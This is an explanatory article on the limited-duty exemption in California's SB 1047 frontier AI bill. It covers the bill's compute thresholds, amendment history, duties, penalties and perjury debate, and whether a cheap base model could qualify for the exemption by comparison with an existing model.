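# Limited-duty exemptions for AI developers: how they work and when a cheap base model could trigger them

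## Frontier AI bills, training compute and the origin of the exemption

A limited-duty exemption is a clause in an AI safety law that releases the developer of a large AI model from most of the law's duties if the developer can show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. The term comes from Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Legislators cut the clause before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed. The problem the clause was meant to address remains, because any law that sorts AI models by size will eventually impose duties on some harmless ones.

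SB 1047 was a frontier AI bill, one that deals only with the most capable general-purpose models and the worst harms they might cause. Such bills don't cover everyday worries like biased hiring tools or deepfakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024) described the aim as guardrails against the more catastrophic possibilities that experts had warned of. The bill defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to do any of the following: help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage; do damage on the same scale by acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; or pose other threats of comparable severity. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model.

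The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. An analysis of the same title by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's subject as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist," which makes them hard to define in legislation.

### Why legislators count computation

Supporters of frontier bills want safeguards in place before training starts, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could lose control of it, before it reaches customers. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do. Legislators therefore look for something a developer knows in advance, usually training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train the model.

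Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. A developer plans the total months ahead because it determines how many chips to rent and for how long. Outsiders can observe it too. Under SB 1047, operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer who used enough capacity intended to train a model covered by the bill. Compute is also somewhat related to what legislators care about, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

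SB 1047 set its training-compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of that. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited a rough calculation by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on an older type of chip.

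Engineers estimate the compute of a language model with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A parameter (also called a weight) is one of the adjustable numbers in a model. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Correcting the parameters afterward takes about twice as much work, which adds four more operations.

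Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of SB 1047's threshold. Reaching the threshold with the same model would take about 42 trillion tokens. The estimate counts only active parameters, and many newer models use only some of their parameters for any given token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time needs only a tenth as much compute as the 400-billion-parameter model to train on the same text.

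Most companies that offer AI products never do this kind of training. They start from a base model, a trained model that someone, often another company, trains further or builds into a product. Further training on new data is called fine-tuning, and it can be extremely cheap. The Committee cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. It compared this with a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for the original training of OpenAI's GPT-4, which is 65 million times as much. Fine-tuning is easiest with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A base model can therefore be cheap either because it took little compute to train or because someone else paid for the compute and gave away the result.

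### What a compute line gets wrong

Training compute measures what a developer put into a model, so legislators who use it as a stand-in for danger will cover some models that pose little danger and miss some that are dangerous.

Some models above the compute threshold will be harmless. A developer might use 10^26 FLOP on a narrow scientific task, train a model inefficiently, or train a large general model that still cannot help anyone build a weapon. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that models of this size might prove completely harmless, and that testing them rigorously might make no sense in five years, when far larger models could exist.

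Some models below the threshold may be dangerous. Training data and model designs improve, so the same compute produces more capable models each year. The Committee thought it unlikely that GPT-4 could cause one of the listed harms, but "not unthinkable" that a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP one day would. The European Union had already set its own threshold at 10^25, a tenth of California's, which suggests that the right threshold was still unsettled.

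Early versions of SB 1047 tried to correct two mistakes that a compute threshold can make, missing capable models and covering harmless ones. A performance clause extended the bill to models below the threshold if their developers could reasonably expect them to match what more than 10^26 FLOP would have produced in 2024. The exemption was for harmless models that the bill still covered. In *Thoughts on SB 1047* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt treated the exemption and the rules on size as the bill's two means of targeting the right models. He guessed that the next generation of models, just above 10^26 FLOP, would still lack hazardous capabilities, so exempt models might be quite common. Mowshowitz likewise described the exemption as a way to deal with false positives.

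The two remedies also depended on each other more than the bill's structure suggests. The performance clause kept its standard at the 2024 level while training methods improved, so cheaper models would have met it each year. Many of those models would by then have been well behind the best available, and their developers would have had the strongest case for an exemption. The exemption did nothing about a dangerous model that stayed below the compute threshold and outside the performance clause, because its developer had no duties to be exempted from.

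### SB 1047 from February to September 2024

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The first version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), called the exemption a "positive safety determination". A developer made one by concluding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a reasonable safety margin and for post-training modifications, meaning changes to the finished model's abilities, such as fine-tuning, added tools or the removal of safeguards.

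In February, the bill already contained both ways of reaching that conclusion. Before training, the developer could argue that the new model would perform worse than an existing model that was plainly harmless or already had a positive safety determination. After training, it could test the model. The bill required the developer to determine, before it began training, whether it could make a positive safety determination.

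The California Legislature's text of 8 April still used the old name. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version of 16 April, replaced it with "limited duty exemption", which describes what the developer gets rather than what it had found. The new version kept the same test but changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer that preferred to carry out the full set of duties could skip the inquiry before training. Wiener told a Senate committee, in a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, that amendments would let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, issue guidance to help developers work out whether a model qualified.

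The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The version it passed, the Senate text, contained both the performance clause and the exemption, with the February standard of proof.

Wiener amended the bill again on 5 June, after it had reached the Assembly, the legislature's lower house. He dropped the performance clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. He kept the exemption but softened its standard. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

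This was the last version with an exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June and approved it by 8 votes to 0, with amendments that removed the exemption. One reason for removing it was that, to claim it, developers had to judge a model before it existed. The amended bill appeared on 20 June. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a public archive of legislation, lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The first seven contained the exemption, under one name or the other.

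Legislators kept amending the bill through the summer. According to Tech Policy Press, the main August amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and changed the developer's general standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Under the final text sent to the governor, a developer had to put security measures, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol in place before it began to train any covered model (the bill's term for a model within its scope), however harmless it expected the model to be.

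Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could fail to cover smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

No developer ever held a limited-duty exemption or its predecessor, a positive safety determination. No regulator ever accepted or rejected a claim, and no court decided what it means to "come close to" a hazardous capability. Any account of how the exemption would have worked therefore relies on its wording and on how people interpreted that wording in 2024.

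### Three senses of "trigger"

Whether a cheap base model could "trigger" an exemption depends on which of three meanings is intended.

- **Making an exemption necessary.** Under the Senate text, a model that matched the 2024 standard of performance could fall within the bill even if better methods had made it much cheaper to train. Its developer would then have owed the full set of duties unless it qualified for an exemption.
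- **Making an exemption available.** A developer about to train a new model could point to an existing one that was exempt or plainly harmless, and claim the exemption on the ground that the new model would be no more capable. Here the existing model is the evidence for the claim, and the developer need not have built anything on top of it.
- **Turning a modifier into a developer.** A company that modifies another company's model normally had almost no duties under the bill, because its product was a derivative model. With enough further training, the law would treat the product as a new model and the company as its original developer. The 5 June text put the limit at 25 percent of the compute that went into the base model, so a base model with less compute behind it had a lower limit. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above, the limit is 9 × 10^24 FLOP; for the model that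 uses 40 billion parameters at a time, it is 9 × 10^23.

A company that passed that limit came under the bill only if its new model also met the test of size and cost. A company below the limit could not have claimed an exemption, because exemptions were open only to models that were not derivatives, and it had little reason to want one. For example, a startup that downloaded an open-weight model in 2024 and fine-tuned it on a few hundred examples would have been below the limit.

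## What the exemption released a developer from, and on what conditions

The 5 June text of SB 1047, the last version with an exemption, defined the exemption in one long sentence. Almost every phrase in that sentence narrowed who could use the exemption or added to what they had to show.

A developer could qualify for a limited-duty exemption under "subdivision (a) or (c) of Section 22603", and both routes dated from the February bill. Subdivision (a) covered comparison with an existing model before training (the comparison route), and subdivision (c) covered tests after training (the testing route). A company could not get an exemption for being small or for having good safeguards.

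The exemption applied to "a covered model that is not a derivative model" rather than to a whole company, so a developer with three covered models would have needed three exemptions.

The developer had to "provide reasonable assurance". In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz explained this as an auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. (He took the explanation from Anthropic's Claude Opus and said it matched his own understanding.)

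The developer had to provide assurance that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would "not come close to possessing" one, even allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications". The bill does not specify how to measure closeness. Post-training modifications included removing a model's safeguards, so the developer had to assume that someone would remove them and could not rely on them to earn an exemption.

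### What made a capability hazardous

The bill's four harms were still mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous crime by a model, and other threats of comparable severity. The 5 June text made the third more specific by requiring that the conduct be a crime if a human did it with the necessary mental state, and that it result in injury to a person, theft, or harm to property. Damage from cyberattacks could come from one incident or several related ones. The $500 million thresholds would have risen with inflation from January 2026. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or modified the model to bring it out.

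The open-ended fourth harm worried critics. Quintin Pope, whom Mowshowitz quoted, started from an FBI estimate that cybercriminals did about $12.5 billion of damage in 2023. If 5 percent of them used the best open model available, that model would have had a part in $625 million of damage, even if it made none of the attacks worse. Mowshowitz answered that $500 million of damage of any kind could not be enough, because that would make the narrower conditions on cyberattacks and autonomous crime pointless. He still wanted clearer wording. By June the text said "grave threats" instead of "threats", which slightly supports his reading.

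The 5 June text also changed the condition that the harm be significantly harder to cause without such a model. "Such a model" now meant a covered model that did not qualify for an exemption, so the comparison was with a world where people still had search engines, smaller models and exempt models. Mowshowitz had proposed a baseline of this kind. The earlier wording excluded every covered model from the comparison, including harmless ones, so a developer might have been blamed because a criminal used its model to run a payroll.

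He also explained why liability could not depend only on whether the criminal had an alternative. Suppose two companies, Acme and Zenith, sell models that give the same help with a cyberattack. Under that test, each could point to the other's model as the alternative, and neither would be liable.

The new baseline made the definitions of hazardous capability and limited-duty exemption depend on each other. Whether Acme's model is hazardous depends on whether Zenith's qualifies for an exemption, and Zenith's qualifies only if it is not hazardous, which depends in turn on Acme's. Mowshowitz accepted that either both models would have the hazardous capability or neither would. The bill does not specify which. A court would presumably have treated both as hazardous, since otherwise any dangerous capability would stop counting as hazardous once two companies had it.

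The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disliked the condition for a different reason. In its bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the committee gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which might fall outside the law because its maker could just as easily have stabbed people without it.

### Duties lifted and duties kept

A developer without an exemption owed everything in the table below.

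| Duty in the 5 June text | What the developer had to do | Did it apply to an exempt model? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the model's weights against theft and escape, including from well-resourced attackers | No |
| Shutdown | Be able to promptly stop every copy under its control | No |
| Safety protocol | Write a protocol that named the tests to run and the results that would support an exemption, follow it, review it yearly and send a copy to the Frontier Model Division | No |
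| Safeguards before release | Take reasonable steps to stop people from causing one of the listed harms with the model or a derivative of it, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained | No |
| Annual certification | Have its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, certify compliance under penalty of perjury | No |
| Incident reports | Report safety incidents to the Division within 72 hours | Yes, for a shorter list of incidents |
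| Re-evaluation | Periodically re-examine its procedures and safeguards as models became more capable | Yes |
| Pricing | Publish a uniform price schedule if it sold access to the model | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Let employees report violations without retaliation, and run an anonymous internal channel | Yes |

A developer that used the comparison route never had to take on the duties the exemption lifted. A developer that used the testing route had to secure the weights, build the shutdown capability and write the protocol before training, and could drop those duties only once its tests supported an exemption.

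The exemption released a developer from the expensive duties, but the bill's wording left others in place. Annual certification was required only for a model "that is not the subject of a limited duty exemption". The requirements for incident reports and re-evaluation had no such limit and applied to the developer of any covered model that was not a derivative. Commentators nevertheless often described the exemption as a complete release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that an exempt model was "not subject to any of downstream requirements of the bill", and in *Thoughts on SB 1047*, Greenblatt described a developer whose tests had found nothing hazardous as "free from any obligations" apart from paperwork.

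An exempt developer did not need to provide security protections, safety protocols or a shutdown capability. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, from the policy newsletter MultiState, mistakenly described these as the conditions for qualifying for an exemption. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* was more accurate in describing the exemption as removing "most safety requirements".

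The most important remaining duty was to report incidents. The theft or leak of an exempt model's weights did not count as an incident. But the developer still had to report if the model, acting without a user's request, materially raised the risk that someone would use a hazardous capability, or if someone used such a capability without authorization. Exempt models were supposed to have no hazardous capabilities, so either report would have suggested that the exemption was a mistake. The bill also counted critical failures of technical or administrative controls as incidents, but its wording leaves unclear how far this applied to exempt models.

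The whistleblower rules gave the state another way to find out about a bad exemption. Employees could go to the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was violating section 22603, which contained the rules on exemptions. Someone who knew that a company had ignored a worrying test result could report it. The rules also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on hazardous capabilities. If someone complained through the company's internal channel, the company had to update them at least once a month.

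Re-evaluation required much less. It covered the procedures and safeguards that the developer had adopted under the bill, and a developer exempt from the start might have adopted none.

### A choice the developer made and certified itself

The developer decided whether its model qualified for an exemption, sent a certificate to the Frontier Model Division and carried on without needing official approval. The Division could charge a fee for the filing. It would review developers' annual certifications and advise the Attorney General on possible violations, but the bill gave it no procedure for rejecting an exemption.

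Claiming an exemption had been optional since April, because a developer could carry out the full set of duties instead. Some critics still believed that nobody could train a model without an exemption, which Mowshowitz attributed to "a hallucination of how the bill works". After training, a developer without an exemption still had to run tests good enough to determine whether one applied, and to report the answer.

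A developer that used the comparison route had to "incorporate all applicable covered guidance" when it judged its model. Covered guidance meant relevant guidance from the Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards, along with the best practices of companies with comparable models. A developer that used the testing route had to implement all covered guidance as one of its duties before training, until the exemption took effect.

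The Division did not have to publish its thresholds and benchmarks for the comparison route until 1 July 2026, so developers claiming the exemption before then would have relied on NIST guidance and their competitors' practices. A method of judging a model that was good enough one year might have fallen short the next because a competitor had adopted a better one. Mowshowitz, who defended the bill, conceded that the open-ended guidance was a good objection to the bill.

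On the comparison route, the developer only had to specify the basis for its conclusion in a certificate made under penalty of perjury. On the testing route, it also had to describe its methods and results and certify that it had complied with all of section 22603. The developer had to file the certificate within 90 days, and no more than 30 days after putting the model into commercial, public or widespread use.

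### Honest errors and unreasonable exemptions

A developer could claim an exemption before training and then find that the finished model was more capable than it had expected. Under the bill, a developer that made "a good faith error" kept its protection if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped.

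Mowshowitz summarized this as having 30 days to report, after which the developer was "fully in the clear". His summary leaves out that the 30 days ran from the end of training, regardless of when the developer noticed the mistake. Developers may take longer than that to learn what a model can do, and outsiders may find out only after release. Stopping would also have achieved little if the developer had already published an open-weight model, because other people's copies would have kept running.

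Under a separate rule, a developer that relied on an "unreasonable limited duty exemption" still had to meet its obligations. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer reached a wrong conclusion because it had failed to take account of weaknesses in its testing or reasonably foreseeable risks. A careless claim that was correct was therefore not unreasonable.

The bill tied foreseeability to what others had already found. A risk or a weakness in testing was foreseeable if, by the time the developer released its model, one of the following had identified it:

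- another developer of a comparable or comparably powerful model;
- NIST, the Division, or an independent standards or testing organization that either of them had cited.

A developer might claim an exemption before training, finish training on 1 March and release its model on 1 May. If its own tests on 20 March show that the model is too capable, it can report the error by 31 March, stop operating the model and stay within the law. If a rival discovers in April that people can easily modify comparable models to help with a weapon, and the developer releases its model without considering this, its exemption is unreasonable. It then owes all the duties it skipped, starting with those due before training. If someone first discovers the problem in July, neither rule applies. The exemption was not unreasonable when the developer relied on it, and the bill has no provision on whether it continues.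 It arguably ends, because the developer can no longer provide the assurance that the exemption depends on.

Developers had some reason to worry about the part of the rule concerning rivals. Read literally, the bill would have held a developer responsible for missing a danger that a competitor had found and kept secret. Mowshowitz took the rule to mean risks that others had "already visibly" foreseen, but the word "visibly" is his, not the bill's. A court might well have read the rule the same way, since a developer can't take account of a danger that others keep secret.

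Mowshowitz also overstated the protection when he called a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions "a complete defense". A developer acting in good faith would still have lost the exemption if it had overlooked a rival's published finding. Greenblatt supported the bill but would have opposed it if, in practice, the state could successfully challenge exemptions even where a developer had effectively ruled out hazardous capabilities.

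### Penalties

The bill set no separate fine for wrongly claiming an exemption. If an exemption failed, the developer was treated as if it had never had one, and the Attorney General could sue over the duties it had neglected. A court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. For a model just over the bill's $100 million minimum, those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The bill did not make clear whether neglecting several duties counted as one violation or several.

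Courts could also award damages, or order a developer to shut the model down or delete its weights. They could order deletion only in response to death, injury, theft, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties would have been available only for violations from 1 January 2026. The 5 June text did not require any such harm or threat for a civil penalty, so a developer could in principle have paid 10 percent for a baseless exemption that had hurt nobody. By August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), developers would face no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent threat.

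### The dispute over perjury

The words "under penalty of perjury" alarmed critics because they raised the possibility of prison. *Block SB 1047* (2024), an article in Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World, described developers as facing "felony perjury" if they applied for an exemption and months or years of compliance work if they did not. In a thread that Mowshowitz quoted, Chau also claimed that a paperwork mistake would become a felony. The venture capital firm a16z, in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities could send a developer to jail. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, in *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, pointed out that the Senate Appropriations Committee had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's main expenses.

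*Block SB 1047* describes a choice that developers did not really face. A developer that turned down the exemption would still have had to certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury. A developer that claimed the exemption by the comparison route would have signed fewer such statements.

Mowshowitz replied that developers need not worry unless they were "outright lying in their paperwork". The blog Astral Codex Ten similarly argued in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that perjury means lying deliberately, which is hard to prove. California law supports them. Under section 118 of the Penal Code, a person commits perjury by willfully stating as true a material matter that "he or she knows to be false". Under the state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), jurors must acquit a defendant who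 actually believed the statement, even if mistakenly. One witness's word is not enough to prove that a statement was false. An attempt to correct the statement can be evidence of honest intent, which would have helped a developer that reported its error in time.

The same instruction contains a warning, mentioned in neither reply, that the law treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to stating a known falsehood. An executive who certified without qualification that a model not yet built would have no hazardous capability would have been stating something nobody could know. It was safer to certify the basis for the developer's conclusion, which is what the bill called for on the comparison route. Prosecutors would still have had to prove an intent to deceive, but a careful lawyer would have had good reason to look closely at the wording.

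Mowshowitz also argued that perjury is rarely prosecuted. He counted 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases. He put California's 2022 total at nine convictions for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, with none in the Northern District, which includes San Francisco. The Northern District is a federal court district, so the California figure appears to be federal as well, whereas a false certificate under SB 1047 would have been a crime under state law. His numbers are therefore weak evidence of what state prosecutors would have done. They also don't answer Chau's further complaint that officials could use the threat selectively against companies they disliked, because prosecutors who seldom enforce a law still have plenty of room to choose whom to charge.

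The argument continued after the exemption ended, because developers still had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury until the August amendments removed the criminal penalties.

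## Claiming the exemption before training, by comparison with another model

A developer that used the comparison route had to show that its planned model would be no stronger than an existing model that was safe. Section 22603(a)(2) of the Senate text set two conditions. The planned model had to perform worse than the comparison model "on all benchmarks" relevant to the performance clause (a benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for scoring models). It also had to have no greater general capability. The bill allowed two kinds of comparison model:

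- a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities";
- a model that already had a limited-duty exemption.

In its text of 5 June, the California Legislature changed the second condition to "an equal or lesser general capability". The same amendments deleted the performance clause, which had described the relevant benchmarks, so a benchmark condition would have had nothing to refer to. The comparison then depended on general capability, which the bill never defined.

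### Which companies the comparison would have helped

Suppose Acme trains a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, tests it, finds nothing dangerous and claims an exemption. A year later Zenith, a smaller company, plans a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The bill covers Zenith's model too, but Zenith can name Acme's as its comparison model, certify its reasons and start training. It needs no shutdown capability or safety protocol. It may never test its model for dangerous capabilities, because the bill requires those tests only of developers that have not claimed an exemption by comparison.

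Greenblatt expected most developers of covered models to be in Zenith's position. He guessed that perhaps three organisations would be far enough ahead to have to build a case from scratch, and that everyone else could point to a stronger exempt model. He thought this was reasonable because the main uncertainty was when models would become dangerous, and only the leading developers would be finding that out.

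A comparison model that the bill doesn't cover could be even older or cheaper. For instance, a company might use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a weather model and compare it with an ordinary chatbot from 2023. Greenblatt thought this would rarely happen, since a model above the compute threshold would normally be stronger than one below it.

The case for letting Zenith off rests on three premises:

1. The comparison model is safe.
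2. Zenith can forecast its model's general capability before training.
3. A model with less general capability also has less hazardous capability.

### Whether the comparison model is safe

In 2024 there were many safe models for developers to use as a comparison. Mowshowitz believed he could give reasonable assurance that every model publicly available then, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, lacked hazardous capabilities.

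An exempt model is harder for an outsider to judge. Acme would have certified its own exemption, and the bill did not require it to publish the certificate or the test results behind it, so Zenith would have been relying on a competitor's private conclusion. That conclusion could also become outdated. Acme had to allow for post-training modifications, but it could hardly allow for methods that did not yet exist, and a model that was harmless in 2025 might do much more with tools available in 2027.

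### Forecasting a model that does not exist

The California Chamber of Commerce called the decision before training a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it until it knew the result. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this argument. The Chamber overlooked that a developer could train under the full set of duties. It also overlooked that the comparison route required Zenith to predict only whether its model would be stronger overall than Acme's.

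Researchers can now put numbers on that kind of prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. The work came from the research institute Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fitted all of these together:

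expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 at its high setting has a capability of 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

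Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. Based on three families of Meta's Llama models, k is estimated at about 0.168. Better methods add roughly 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5.

Zenith plans to use a third of Acme's compute, which would lower its model's capability by 0.168 × ln 3, or about 0.18 units. But it trains a year later, and if its methods have improved at the average rate, it gains 0.3 units. Its model would then be about 0.12 units stronger than Acme's, and Zenith could not use the comparison. Across the range of estimates for methods, Zenith's model could be anywhere from 0.08 units weaker to 0.32 units stronger. Zenith would know its own methods better than an outsider does, and could train small versions first. A company that is a year behind in compute may not be behind in capability, so the forecast would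 be most reliable for companies that are far behind.

Ho and colleagues also checked how a forecast made in September 2024 would have done. They picked that date as a hard test, since every model that advanced the frontier afterward was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Extending the trend in the best models' scores would have only slightly underestimated the following year's scores, which is encouraging. But the test covered the trend among leading models, which is easier to forecast than one company's next model. Underestimates are also the errors that matter for safety, because a developer that underestimates its model claims an exemption it should not have.

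Reasoning training can also make a smaller model score higher than a larger one. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it appeared in 2025, scores 2.09 on the scale, while the smaller o3-mini scores 2.29 at its high setting. A developer that forecast only its model's abilities after the first stage of training would have missed much of what later stages add. The bill required developers to allow for post-training modifications, so that omission would have been hard to excuse.

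### The trouble with "all benchmarks"

Greenblatt objected to the first condition in the Senate text because, read literally, a requirement to score lower on *all* benchmarks could be very noisy. He suggested relaxing it somewhat. Suppose the weaker of two models has a 95 percent chance of scoring lower on any one benchmark. With 20 benchmarks and independent errors, it would score lower on all of them only 36 percent of the time. Real errors are partly shared, so the true figure would be higher, but a plainly weaker model could still fail the condition by chance.

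Noise of this sort is common. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and describe the noise in aggregate scores as substantial enough to make it unclear when a ranking reflects a real difference. Scores at the extremes of a benchmark are especially uninformative. If two models both score zero on a very hard mathematics test, neither has "lower performance", however much their general capabilities differ. In a toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, the capability estimate has a margin of 0.75 points in one example, but 4 points for an AI model that scores 95 percent, because the benchmark is nearly saturated.

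Requiring a lower score on every benchmark prevented a developer from hiding one strong subject behind several weak ones, as an average would have allowed. But the benchmarks were those "commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models, and they hardly cover dangerous subjects such as hacking and virology. A developer could find that its model scored lower on every benchmark without learning anything about its skill in those subjects, so Greenblatt's relaxation would have reduced safety only slightly.

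### Weak in general, strong in one field

The most important premise is that a less generally capable model is also less dangerous. The evidence for it starts with how well a single number predicts performance. Ho and colleagues' single capability figure accounts for an average of 71 percent of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent across those with more than 40. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The median is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories such as mathematics and coding.

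These figures make the premise look slightly stronger than it is. A model from 2025 will score higher than one from 2019 on any benchmark, so samples that span many years produce high correlations. Zenith needs to compare two models that are fairly close in capability, and the ranking of such models varies more from one benchmark to another.

It is also unclear why one number works so well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which looks for the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. A second, much weaker component distinguished models that were good at working as agents but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models. The article describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single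 underlying ability drives all the scores, so a developer can only make a model better across the board. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once.

The comparison route is safe in the deep world, but in the contingent world a company with a mediocre general model could spend its money on training hacking skills, and its general scores would barely change. Epoch AI took the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

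Epoch AI's general index, built by the same approach, contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a separate cyber index (*Domain-specific ECI*). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an early version of the cyber index and estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

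A jump like that does not prove that cyber skill no longer rises with general skill, because the same models' general skill may have jumped too. According to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw Mythos Preview's results as probably a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disputes that there was an unexpected jump. Both positions support the premise, at least for general-purpose models.

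SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that biological capability has risen across successive generations of general-purpose models. SecureBio expects it to follow the path of cyber capability. The organisation combines its biology test results using the same method as Epoch AI's index. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers trained them to refuse risky questions. A low score caused by such refusals would not have supported an exemption, because safeguards did not count.

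Specialised biology models fit the premise worst. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field. RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool that the University of Washington released in December 2025, is one example. It is open-source and about ten times faster than its predecessor, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). It would do badly on any test of general knowledge, but such a test would not measure what it can do with proteins. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reports that fewer than 3 percent of the biology models in the dataset had any safeguards.

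Skill at protein design is still a long way from a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory work. Most biology models also use far too little compute for SB 1047 to have covered them, so the main worry is a very large biology model. Greenblatt expected the comparison with an uncovered model to suit developers that used a lot of compute on a narrow field. That comparison would be sound for a weather model but nearly worthless for a virology model.

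The bill offered some protection because a virology company still had to provide reasonable assurance and could not safely have relied on poor mathematics scores. But that standard did not require the company to run a biology test before claiming the exemption.

**Autonomous crime.** The bill's third harm involved a model acting on its own. That risk depends on what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between how safely models tend to behave and their general quality as rated by users. So a weaker model is not reliably less likely to attempt a serious crime, though it may be less able to commit one.

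The premise holds fairly well for an ordinary general-purpose model that is well behind its comparison model. It gets weaker as the two models get closer, and it fails for a model its developer built for a dangerous subject.

### When the first exemption fails

Greenblatt asked what would happen to Zenith if it relied on an exemption that Acme had claimed and a court later decided that Acme's exemption was invalid. The bill did not answer this question.

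Zenith could argue that the bill required only that Acme's model be "the subject of" an exemption when Zenith made its comparison, and that it was. The rule on unreasonable exemptions gives this some support, because it did not void a bad exemption for everyone else. The Attorney General could reply that an exemption "applies if" the developer can provide reasonable assurance, so if Acme never could, its model was never exempt and Zenith had no valid comparison model.

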